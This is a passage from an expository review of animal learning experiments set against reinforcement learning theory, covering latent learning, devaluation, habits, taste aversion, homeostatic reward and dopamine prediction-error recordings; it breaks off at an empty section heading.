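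Psychologists argued about this result for decades. Many thought of learning as a telephone switchboard that connects each stimulus to a response, as *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes, whereas Tolman thought that rats formed something like a map. His opponents reasonably objected that the maze may have contained some reward even without food. *Tell me why* attributes the second group's small improvement to the relief of getting out. The unfed rats could then have stored small values along the correct route, and the food could have given them a reason to hurry. Robert Jensen's *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised the common claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement.

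*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn that better separates the two explanations. One group of rats explored a maze and always left it from the place where food would later be. Another group explored for as long but left from wherever they happened to be. Other rats only got used to confinement. Once there was food, the first group learned fastest, as expected if leaving the maze is a small reward. But the second group also learned faster than the rats that had not explored, even though leaving the maze could not have favoured any one route for them.

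Model-based learning accounts for this easily. A rat that knows where each turn leads needs only one meal to work out which turns are worth taking. Menezes and colleagues simulated a cheaper method called the successor representation. For each action in each place, the learner stores how often it expects to visit every other place afterwards, with later visits counted for less. It then calculates the value of action a in place s as

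Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, s′, a) R(s′)

where M is the expected number of visits to place s′, R is the reward there, and the sum runs over all places. Suppose that turning left at some junction gives an M of 0.8 for the goal box. While the box is empty, the turn is worth 0.8 × 0 = 0. When the learner finds a reward of 5 in the box, the turn is immediately worth 4, and the values of all the other turns change in the same way. The learner acquires M by a temporal-difference rule that counts visits in place of rewards, so it has errors to learn from even in an empty maze.

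In the simulations, once the reward appeared, programs that had explored for 50 trials without reward learned faster than programs that had not explored. As with Karn and Munn's rats, the advantage was greatest when the exploratory trials had ended at the future goal. But Menezes and colleagues helped those programs by making them repeatedly replay the experience of staying at the goal, to represent the time a rat spends shut in the goal box. The simulations show that a learner can acquire a usable map through prediction errors, so latent learning is evidence against learning from reward alone, but not against learning from prediction errors.

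### Food that has lost its worth

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether a rat that presses a lever knows what the lever produces. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received a second food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then paired the lever's food with illness for one group and the free food with illness for the other, so each group became averse to one food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving any food, those averse to the lever's food pressed less than those averse to the free food. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness itself does not explain the difference.

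The last test had to be done without food, because otherwise the rats could have learned during it that pressing now produced something nasty. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain that Thorndike's and Tolman's theories make different predictions here. For Thorndike, the reward strengthens the link between the lever and pressing but is not part of what the rat learns, so the rat should press as much as before. For Tolman, the rat has learned that pressing produces this particular food, so it should press less once it no longer wants the food.

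A model-free program behaves like Thorndike's rat. If pressing has a stored value of 1, an illness that follows the food at some other time leaves that value unchanged, because the program doesn't store which reward produced it. A model-based program works through the sequence again. Pressing delivers a pellet, going to the food tray gets it, and eating it is now worth 0 or less, so pressing is worth no more than 0.

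After much longer training, rats in several experiments kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call this a habit, as opposed to a goal-directed action, which depends on how much the animal currently values the outcome. In reinforcement learning terms, the rats appeared to start out model-based and become model-free.

### Two controllers in one animal

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain contains both model-based and model-free learners and uses whichever is more certain about the action in question. Model-based learning makes better use of limited experience, because each new fact immediately affects the value of every action that leads up to it. However, it has to calculate those values, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the calculation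 adds some error. Model-free learning avoids this error by looking up stored values, but these are unreliable at first because value spreads back slowly from the reward to earlier actions.

In their simulations, the model-based learner's estimates were more certain early in training. With long training, the stored value of the lever press became more reliable, and pressing turned into a habit. The model also accounts for two exceptions. Rats that perform two different actions for two different foods stay goal-directed even after extensive training. In the model, this happens because experience is spread over more actions and situations, which leaves the stored values uncertain. Going to the food tray also remains sensitive to the food's worth after the lever press has become a habit. The tray is only one step from the food, so the model-based calculation is short and leaves little room for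 error. The evidence for this second exception is weaker, because the effect in the main experiment was significant only after the researchers pooled three groups of rats.

Experiments on rats with brain damage support the idea of two controllers. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task roughly normally but stay goal-directed however long they train. After damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. A single controller that gradually shifted from goal-directed to habitual would not obviously produce both results.

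Daw and colleagues aimed at a general explanation and did not try to fit the rats' response rates closely. Without the assumption about calculation errors, the model-based learner would have no disadvantage after long training, and the model would not explain why habits form. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses a different rule to reproduce the effect of long training, in which the animal weighs the accuracy of calculation against the time it takes. The behaviour alone does not show which rule, if either, is right.

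### How reliable is the shift to habit?

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* says that a lengthy series of animal studies showed the effect of long training. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a later review, notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions. They still pressed the alcohol lever less if they had just drunk alcohol than if they had just drunk sucrose. Some rats became less sensitive to this difference over time, and others became more sensitive.

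The evidence from people is weaker still. An experiment by Tricomi and colleagues found the expected shift. Volunteers pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they were tired of it. After one day of training they pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits: Five Failures in Experimental Habit Induction* reports two failed attempts to reproduce this result, and two other teams also failed to reproduce it.

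Those teams noticed that most of their volunteers kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after one day of training, and suggested that the task produces habits very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) proposed a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of snacks and turning one of the two outcomes from a gain into a loss. Three days of training again produced no more habit than one day, but this time most students stopped pressing for the bad outcome. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The teams' original data similarly showed more apparent habit where the devaluation had worked less well.

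The evidence that moderately trained rats adjust their behaviour to an outcome's current worth is therefore stronger than the evidence that practice turns this behaviour into habit. That adjustment is enough to refute a purely model-free account of instrumental learning, even if the change to habit depends on details of the task.

### Taste goes with illness, and light with shock

John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966), in *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, tested whether animals associate any cue with any outcome equally well. Rats drank flavoured water from a tube, and each lick also set off a flash of light and a click. Some of the rats were then made ill with X-rays or a drug, and others received electric shocks. Garcia and Koelling later tested the rats with flavoured water alone and with plain water accompanied by the light and click. The rats that had been ill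 avoided the flavoured water but drank the "bright-noisy" water. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule in its usual form cannot produce this result. Its learning rate is αβ, where α depends on the cue and β on the outcome. If taste gains more strength than light when illness follows, α must be larger for taste. But each cue's α is the same when shock follows, so taste should gain more strength then too, whatever the value of β. A modeller can fit the data only by giving each combination of cue and outcome its own learning rate.

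Simple reward learning also has difficulty explaining learning over long delays. Rats learn to avoid a taste after a single illness that begins an hour or more later, and some experiments have found aversions after delays of several hours. Skinner, by contrast, told dog trainers that a delay of one second destroys much of a reward's effect. Suppose an eligibility trace loses a tenth of its strength every second. After a minute, 0.9^60 of it remains, or about 0.002, and after an hour almost nothing does. A much slower trace would still be strong when the illness came, but it would also give credit to everything else the rat had seen, heard and done since the taste. The delay does have limits. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) used rats that received the drug six hours after drinking sucrose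 as a comparison group, because earlier work had found no loss of value at that delay.

Species also differ in which cues they connect with illness. Hardy Wilcoxon and two colleagues (1971) gave rats and quail water that was both blue and sour, and made them ill half an hour later. Afterwards, the rats avoided sour water but not blue water, while the quail avoided blue water more strongly than sour water. Quail find food by sight, and rats rely heavily on smell and taste, so each species seems to have inherited a tendency to connect illness with the kind of cue it uses to choose food.

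A reinforcement learning program can have such a tendency if its designer builds it in. The designer could give tastes a trace that lasts for hours and connects only with illness, or could start the program with strong expectations about which events cause which. Either change would help with credit assignment, since an animal that suspects only its recent meals has far fewer possible causes to consider. But a modeller has to learn from biology that rats suspect tastes and quail suspect colours, because the theory of reinforcement learning doesn't predict it.

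### Pigeons that peck away their food

If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, a hungry pigeon soon starts to peck the key, although the food comes whether it pecks or not. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) note in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* that this procedure produces reliable pecking sooner than rewarding the bird only when it pecks. David and Harriet Williams (1969) changed the procedure so that a peck at the lit key cancelled the food for that trial. The birds pecked less than before, but they kept pecking and lost food as a result. Psychologists call this negative automaintenance.

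Pecking never produced food under this arrangement, so the law of effect does not predict that pecking would continue. The continued pecking looks like a controlled version of the Brelands' failures. Chicks showed something similar in an experiment by Wayne Hershberger (1986), in which a food cup moved away when a chick approached and came nearer when it retreated. The chicks could not learn to run away from the cup to get the food.

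Dayan and colleagues built a model in which an innate tendency to peck competes with what the pigeon has learned from the consequences. Let q(wait) and q(peck) be the learned values of the two actions, and v the average food per trial. The balance in favour of waiting is

x = (1 − ω)(q(wait) − q(peck)) − ωv

where ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the innate tendency. The pigeon waits with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μx)), and μ controls how sharply it favours the stronger side. Dayan and colleagues set μ at 5.

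With experience, q(wait) approaches 1 and q(peck) approaches 0. If ω is 0, x is 1 and the pigeon waits on more than 99% of trials. It eventually waits on about 95% of trials when ω is 0.2 and about 38% when ω is 0.8, although it has learned the value of both actions correctly. The pecking persists without taking over because the innate tendency is proportional to v. When the pigeon waits more, it gets more food, so the lit key becomes a better predictor of food and the urge to peck strengthens. More pecking then reduces the food it gets, which weakens the urge.

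The model shows that a prediction of reward can work against getting the reward. It does not explain why pecking is the innate response, because the modellers labelled it that way. They also chose ω by hand, and suggest that evolution may have set it high because approaching signs of food is usually a good idea. Swapping the labels "peck" and "wait" would make no difference to the mathematics of reinforcement learning, but the two actions are very different for a pigeon.

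### Salt that becomes attractive overnight

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed rats' bodily needs instead of their food. The rats received a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth whenever one lever slid into the cage, and they learned to keep away from that lever. A different lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and they approached and nibbled it. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that produced a strong need for sodium, which they had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats immediately approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted any salt in their new state.

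A model-free learner would have stored a negative value for the salt lever, and only new experience could raise it. The rats behaved differently without any such experience, because their bodily state had changed.

Berridge and Robinson distinguish between "wanting" and "liking", using quotation marks because they mean brain processes that need not be conscious. "Liking" is the pleasure of a taste, which they measure from facial reactions. A rat licks its lips at sugar and gapes at something bitter, as a human baby does. "Wanting" is the motivation to approach something or work for it. The two usually go together, but in the salt experiment the lever became "wanted" before the rats could have found out that they now liked salt. Berridge and Robinson think that the two also separate in addiction, when people crave a drug that they no longer enjoy much. A basic reinforcement learning program,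 which has a single reward number and stored predictions of it, does not make this distinction.

### Reward as a return toward a set point

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that reward depends on the state of the body. The body has a set point for each quantity it regulates, such as sodium, water or temperature. Let D be the distance between the present state of the body and its set points. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

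r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point for sodium is 100 units and a squirt of salt water adds 20. A rat that starts at 100 ends at 120, so its distance from the set point rises from 0 to 20 and the reward is −20. A deprived rat that starts at 60 ends at 80, so its distance falls from 40 to 20 and the same squirt gives a reward of +20. A second squirt would give the deprived rat another 20. Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula, which can make D rise increasingly steeply away from the set point. If D were the square of the distance, for example, the first squirt would be worth 1,600 − 400 = 1,200 and the second only 400, so the same amount of salt would be worth more to an animal in greater need.

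The formula resembles the bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell, with −D as the potential, and it prevents a similar kind of cheating, in which an animal might gain reward by starving itself to enjoy its next meal more. In the simple version, falling 40 units below the set point gives a reward of −40 and climbing back gives +40, so the round trip adds up to zero. If the recovery comes one step later and the discount factor is 0.9, it counts for only 36, and the total is −4. Keramati and Gutkin proved more generally that, with discounting, the policy that collects the most of this reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time. Klopf had treated maximising and homeostasis as rival accounts of behaviour, but with this definition of reward they lead to the same actions.

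An older objection to such theories is that rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories and so does not reduce hunger. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the animal uses taste to estimate what a food will do for its body, and that its estimate for saccharin is wrong.

Their formula makes the reward for salt depend on need, but that alone does not explain the salt experiment. A model-free learner with this reward would still have the old negative value stored for the lever. The rats must also have had a model in which the lever predicted salt. And some inherited mechanism must have made salt attractive when they were short of sodium, since they had never had the chance to learn that it would help.

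Lever pressing often responds more slowly to changes in need. Balleine and colleagues describe rats that had learned to perform two actions in a row for food pellets, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. When the rats were full, they did less of the second action but just as much of the first. They did less of the first only after they had eaten the pellets while full. In this and similar experiments, the rats apparently had to taste a food to learn that its value had changed before they adjusted actions further from the food. Balleine and colleagues call this incentive learning.

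The same pattern appeared with illness. Sixteen thirsty rats worked for sucrose through a two-action sequence in a single session, and half were given a drug that made them ill immediately afterwards. The next day, with no sucrose available, those rats did less of the second action than the others but no less of the first. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sucrose again after the illness did less of the first action too. Robert Rescorla had found that rats pressed less after one illness even without tasting the food again. But his rats did not have to push a flap to reach the food, so pressing was a step closer to the food.

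A model-based learner that always used the current worth of food would have adjusted both actions at once. These rats behaved as if their model contained an old estimate of the food's worth, which only tasting could update, while their responses close to the food followed the body's state directly. The salt rats' behaviour may also have followed the body's state directly, since they approached a cue and did not have to press anything for the salt. If so, the theory also needs to separate learned actions from innate approach, much as Dayan and colleagues proposed for pigeons.

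Bodily need also affects how fast an animal works. Niv (2007), in *Cost Benefit Tonic Phasic*, suggests that need does this through the overall rate of reward. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so the rat loses more reward when it pauses. It therefore benefits from doing everything faster, including actions unrelated to food.

### Responses that return after extinction

The basic equations treat extinction as complete unlearning, but animals keep some of what they learned. Pavlov found that a dog's extinguished salivation partly returned after a rest, although no further food had followed the signal. Mark Bouton and David King (1983) showed that the return of an extinguished response can also depend on place. They taught rats to fear a tone by following it with shock in one box, then played the tone without shock in a different box until the fear had gone. When they played it in the first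 box again, the fear came back.

One explanation is that the animal sorts its experience into situations and learns a separate value for each. When the shocks suddenly stop, the rat concludes that something has changed and starts a new record, in which the tone is harmless. It keeps the old record, and returning to the original box is a sign that the old record applies again. Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv developed a model of this kind in 2010. The learner in their model can still learn every value from prediction errors, but it must first work out which situation it is in.

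The idea predicts that if the shocks become rare gradually, the rat should notice no sudden change and keep revising the old record, so less fear should return later. Gershman and colleagues tested this in 2013 by giving some rats occasional shocks, further and further apart, while the fear was supposed to fade. Less fear later returned in these rats than in rats whose shocks had stopped abruptly, even though they had received more shocks in total. An account that adds up how often the tone and the shock occurred together would predict more fear.

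### Which findings threaten the wider theory?

Latent learning and sensitivity to devaluation show that model-free learning cannot fully explain animal behaviour, but they do not refute reinforcement learning as a whole. Model-based methods are a standard part of it, and a program that uses one will also learn from exploring a maze without food and stop working for an outcome that has lost its value. The return of extinguished responses is hard to explain if a learner keeps one value per cue, but easier to explain if it can tell situations apart. The experiment with gradually rarer shocks supports the latter explanation, whose proponents had predicted the result.

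The salt experiment also refutes the assumption that a given event always has the same reward. Reinforcement learning does not require that assumption, because a designer can include bodily state in the situation and let reward depend on it. Incentive learning is harder to fit into reinforcement learning, because it suggests that different responses in the same animal use different estimates of a food's value.

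Taste aversion and negative automaintenance are more serious problems for the wider framework. The framework describes how a learner should change its predictions and choices, given a set of situations, actions and rewards. It does not predict that a rat will connect illness with taste but hardly at all with light, or that a pigeon will treat pecking differently from every other action. Modellers added both facts to their equations after experimenters had discovered them.

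A pigeon that gives up food to peck a lit key could still be maximising reward if the pecking is itself rewarding. This defence of the theory needs further evidence, because anyone can explain any behaviour by inventing a reward for it. An experimenter could test whether pigeons will work at some other task for the chance to peck a lit key, and whether the strength of that preference matches the amount of food they give up.

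## Recordings of dopamine neurons during reward learning

Many learning rules can produce the same behaviour in an animal, but brain recordings can show whether neural activity changes as a particular rule requires. The best-known match is between the temporal-difference (TD) error and the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger.

Most of these neurons are in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres run mainly to the striatum, but also to the frontal cortex. The striatum includes the caudate, which responded to hand signals in the dog scans, and the dorsolateral region that rats need to form habits. Its lower part, the ventral striatum, contains the nucleus accumbens.

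Researchers linked dopamine with reward long before they linked it with TD learning. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effect on other neurons. Rats will press a bar to stimulate their own dopamine pathways through an electrode, often choosing this over food or sex. Drugs that block dopamine receptors make animals slower to learn to press a bar for food.

### Monkeys, a light and a drop of juice

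*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) combined TD theory with about a decade of recordings from awake monkeys. A fine electrode next to a single neuron picked up each electrical impulse the neuron fired. In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice.

At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on. The neurons then fired in response to the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate when the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed these responses.

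If the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the light comes on at unpredictable times, the TD error (reward plus next value minus current value) is as follows:

| Event | Reward | Next value | Present value | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Light after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Expected juice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
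| Expected juice missing | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

Simpler explanations don't fit every row of the table. If the neurons signalled pleasure, they would presumably have kept responding to the juice after training. If they signalled surprise, they should have fired more, not less, when the juice failed to arrive. The dip in firing came at a moment when nothing happened, so something in the monkey's brain must have been tracking when the juice was due.

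Schultz and colleagues also mention experiments that changed when the juice arrived. The burst came back when the juice was half a second early or late. Firing also dipped at the usual time when the juice was late, but not when it was early. A TD model with a separate prediction for each moment after the light would still predict juice at the usual time, so it would produce a dip in both cases. A modeller can avoid the dip after early juice by assuming that the juice cancels the remaining prediction.

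A morsel of apple produced the same kind of burst as juice, but a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not. Most new stimuli also produced a burst the first few times the monkey encountered them. Basic TD learning doesn't predict this, because it gives a new stimulus a value of 0. A learner that gave new stimuli a positive starting value would show these bursts.

The 1997 comparison mainly concerned the pattern of responses, not their exact size. A later review, *Updating dopamine reward signals*, describes a closer test. Monkeys worked through several steps in which reward became more likely toward the end, so the total future reward was greatest in the middle. The size of the dopamine responses closely followed the TD error calculated for each step. Other researchers have found the basic pattern in rats, mice and humans using several methods, and Dudhabhate and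 Costa consider it one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

The idea that dopamine neurons signal this error is now called the reward prediction error hypothesis. In its original form, the hypothesis held that all these neurons signal roughly the same number. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that a single number does not show which reward was better than expected, so an animal that relied on it alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

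### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

A standard TD learner stores the average reward it expects, so it gives the same value to a guaranteed reward of 5 and to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Computer scientists later developed distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the range of possible rewards and how likely each one is. This can at least double the performance of some programs. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for this kind of learning in mice.

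A program can learn a distribution of rewards by keeping many predictions, each with its own relative weighting of positive errors (the reward was better than predicted) and negative errors (it was worse). Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 10 half the time and nothing the other half. A predictor that weights both kinds of error equally settles at 5. One that gives positive errors three times the weight settles at 7.5, where a positive error of 2.5, multiplied by three, balances a negative error of 7.5. One with the opposite weighting settles at 2.5. If the reward is always 5, all three settle at 5, so the spread of the predictions shows how uncertain the reward is.

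If dopamine neurons worked like this, the same reward would raise the firing of some and lower the firing of others. Dabney and colleagues analysed recordings from the ventral tegmental area of mice that received an unpredictable amount of liquid on each trial, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Experimenters had made the dopamine neurons sensitive to light so that a flash would identify them. A 5-microlitre drop raised firing significantly above the normal rate in 13 of the 40 neurons and lowered it significantly below that rate in 10. Some neurons switched from below-normal to above-normal firing between the two smallest amounts, and others between the two largest.

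Measurement noise does not explain these differences, because a neuron's switching point in one half of the trials predicted its switching point in the other half. Differences between mice don't fully explain them either, because in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, the same drop raised the firing of 6 of the 16 neurons and lowered the firing of 5.

In a second task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded optimistically to the 50% smell, closer to their response to the 90% smell, and 9 responded pessimistically. Chance alone would produce about three such neurons in total.

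The theory also predicts that neurons with high switching points respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones. Dabney and colleagues found this too, and it is better evidence for the theory than the differences between neurons alone, which could have many causes. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same relationship in single neurons in primate frontal cortex.

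Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200 milliseconds after each drop, when firing rose regardless of the amount, so the distributional account applies only to the later part of the response. Their findings do not show why some neurons weight good surprises more heavily. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* suggests that the difference comes from how each neuron scales the rewards it responds to.

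### Neurons with different time horizons

The original hypothesis also assumed a single discount factor. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in eight mice. Each of four smells signalled a different delay before water arrived, of about 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.4 seconds. The researchers identified 78 dopamine neurons by their response to light and analysed the 50 that met criteria such as a strong enough response to the smells.

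On average, the neurons fired less for smells that meant a longer wait. But some responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest wait, while others responded gradually less as the wait grew. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Water 3.75 seconds away keeps about two-thirds of its value with a factor of 0.9, but only about 1% with a factor of 0.3.

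A learner with several discount factors can separate the size of a reward from its delay. With a factor of 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 4 after three seconds are both worth 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, the first is worth 0.9 and the second about 2.9, so a learner with both factors can tell the two rewards apart.

Masset and colleagues used the pattern of firing across the neurons to estimate how long the mice expected to wait. For the three longer delays, but not the shortest, their estimates were better than those from a model with a single discount factor.

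These differences might explain why people and animals often discount the first short delay steeply and further delays more gently. Producing this pattern requires a mixture of discount factors. If half the neurons have a factor of 0.9 per second and half have 0.1, the average value of a reward drops by 50% in the first second of delay and by 18% in the next. However, the neurons' discount factors did not correlate with a measure of discounting based on the mice's anticipatory licking, so the experiment does not show that this mixture controls behaviour.

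A doctoral thesis by Sousa (2024), *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two ideas. Its main experiment, published as *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), used 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, 17 of them from one mouse. Some smells signalled water after different delays, and others signalled different possible amounts after three seconds. Sousa could calculate a map of how much water was likely to come, and when, from 450 milliseconds of firing after a smell. The map predicted an earlier reward on trials when the mice started licking earlier.

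Sousa found that the neurons' discount factors shifted when the experimenters removed the shortest or longest delay. Masset and colleagues recorded 43 neurons in two different tasks and found a correlation of 0.45 between their discount factors in one task and the other. The two results are compatible if the whole population adjusts to the task while the neurons roughly keep their ranking by discount factor.

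Neither study shows that the brain uses the map. Researchers can extract the expected delay mathematically, but the neurons receiving the dopamine may not be able to carry out the same procedure.

### Dopamine that climbs toward a reward

In 2013 Howe and colleagues measured dopamine levels in the striatum of rats running through mazes, and found that dopamine rose steadily as the rats approached a reward they fully expected. The basic TD model doesn't predict this rise, because no step in a well-learned maze is surprising, so the TD error should stay at zero until the end. The rising signal looked more like value or motivation than a TD error.

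Dudhabhate and Costa point out that TD learning can produce these ramps if value rises steeply enough near the goal. Suppose a rat's estimate of value doubles every second, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.75, the first error is 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 0.5 and the next two are 1 and 2, so the error rises. With a factor of 0.5, every error is 0. With a factor of 0.25, the errors are −0.5, −1 and −2, so the error falls.

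Masset and colleagues found neurons of all these kinds. They analysed 90 dopamine neurons from 13 mice, recorded while a virtual corridor moved past and water arrived after about seven seconds. Firing ramped up significantly in 53 neurons and ramped down in 32. A model in which the neurons shared one estimate of value but had different discount factors reproduced this variety, including neurons whose firing changed direction partway through.

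This explanation requires some of the errors to persist, whereas ordinary TD learning would keep correcting the values until the errors were gone. Errors would persist if the neurons shared one estimate of value, because no single set of values can remove the error for every discount factor at once. But Masset and colleagues got similar results when they gave each neuron its own values and a shared expectation of when the reward would come. The ramps are therefore compatible with TD learning, but do not show which version of it is right.

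*Tamping Ramping* proposes instead that the ramps reflect a slower signal that controls how vigorously the animal works. This signal is proportional to the value of the next situation, so it rises as the reward gets closer. Running speed did not follow the dopamine level closely, but the rats had to slow down for the turns, so speed may be a poor measure of effort.

### Errors about actions and information

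Dopamine neurons differ in the genes they express, in the regions they connect to, and in what makes them fire. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, reward prediction errors are clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reported that most responding neurons signalled reward, while smaller shares responded to physically striking events, risk or punishment. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, found that information about reward and about the animal's behaviour was spread unevenly across groups of dopamine neurons.

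Greenstreet and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine in the rear part of the striatum signals an error in predicting the animal's own actions. They measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor, which glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it, while mice chose left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine rose when a mouse moved to make its choice, and it rose less as the choice became more predictable.

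This action prediction error is the difference between what the animal does and how strongly it already tends to do it. If a mouse goes left on 20% of the trials with a certain sound, the error when it goes left is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Once it goes left on 90% of those trials, the error is 0.1. Learning from this error strengthens whatever the animal does often, regardless of reward. Such learning could build habits like those of the rats that kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. It cannot pick out good actions, so something else, such as ordinary reward learning, would first have to make the right action common.

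Other experiments involve associations that animals learn without reward. In sensory preconditioning, an experimenter presents cue A followed by cue B without reward, and then pairs B alone with reward. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, dopamine neurons then respond to A, although reward has never followed A. Basic TD learning predicts no response to A, because B had no value yet when it followed A.

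As with Tolman's rats, model-based learning can explain this. An animal that has learned that A leads to B can work out A's value once B predicts reward. The dopamine response would still be a reward prediction error, but calculated from a prediction that includes the link between A and B.

Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, which is harder to explain. If an animal expects one flavour of drink and gets another that it likes equally well, the error in value is zero, but the prediction of flavour was wrong. The argument depends on the animal valuing the two drinks equally, because even a slight preference would produce a small reward error. Costa and colleagues concluded in 2025 that dopamine in the striatum signals errors about several kinds of information. Dudhabhate and Costa cite that study as evidence that dopamine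 contributes to learning even when there is no reward.

### Mice that learned half the task

Most recordings come from animals that already know the task. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) followed mice from their first day of training. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to move the pattern to the centre. Of 40 mice, 30 reached at least 70% correct, typically after 19 days.

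Some mice learned to respond to the patterns on both sides. Others learned to respond to only one, say the left, and turned the wheel the other way whenever they did not see a pattern there. Both strategies worked about equally well, because a pattern that was not on the left was always on the right. A mouse's early preference for turning one way predicted which pattern it would later use.

Liebana and colleagues measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum with a fluorescent sensor. At first, dopamine rose mainly when the mice got water. As they learned, it began to rise when a pattern appeared and rose less for the water, much as in Schultz's monkeys. But in a mouse that used only the left pattern, dopamine rose for that pattern and hardly at all for the right one. Water after the right pattern still produced a large response, as if the mouse had not expected it.

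The mouse was equally likely to be correct on either side, so it had as much reason to expect water on one side as on the other. If it was right 80% of the time, a prediction error based on all the information it used to choose would be 0.2 when water arrived on either side. The dopamine signal instead reflected a prediction based only on the pattern the mouse had learned, and not on the absence of that pattern, which was also informative.

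This result counts against the assumption that dopamine reflects all the predictions behind an animal's choices, but it doesn't refute TD learning, because the TD rule does not specify which features of a situation a prediction uses. Liebana and colleagues reproduced the results with a multilayered network in which several error signals each adjusted only some of the connections. Dopamine behaved differently in the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum, where it barely responded to water even at the start of training, when a reward prediction error should have been large.

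### Extending TD learning or replacing it

Dudhabhate and Costa describe two ways to respond to these findings. One is to keep TD learning but add different discount factors, optimistic and pessimistic predictors, or separate values for different features of a task. These additions all still involve a difference between received and predicted reward. *Reward Bases* applies this approach to the problem of the thirsty animal. A learner stores separate values for food and water and weights them by its current needs, so its preferences can change immediately without planning. The paper offers preliminary evidence that some dopamine neurons respond more to errors about one type of reward than the other.

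The other response is to replace TD learning. Dudhabhate and Costa think that no adjustment to the reward prediction error can explain dopamine's role in learning without reward, or in controlling how readily an animal learns about a cue. They list several alternatives, including that dopamine signals how noticeable an event is, that it helps animals infer causes, and that it signals errors in all of an animal's predictions, not only those about reward but also those about flavours and sequences of events. Costa's experiments are part of the evidence for replacing TD learning, but the review also gives a fair account of what extended TD models can explain.

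Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine signals mostly match simple TD learning in tasks that simple TD learning can solve. The many successful replications therefore provide little evidence about tasks in which an animal has to learn a sequence or notice a change of flavour. But extensions of TD learning can become too flexible, because a modeller who can choose a discount factor for each neuron, the shape of the value function and the features used for each prediction can fit a wide range of recordings.

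Distributional learning predicted a link between neurons' switching points and how they weight good and bad surprises, which counts in its favour. The TD explanation of ramps has less support because modellers developed it after Howe and colleagues found the ramps. The evidence for some kind of prediction error is strong, but the recordings no longer support the claim that all dopamine neurons send a single error about reward.

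### What recordings cannot show

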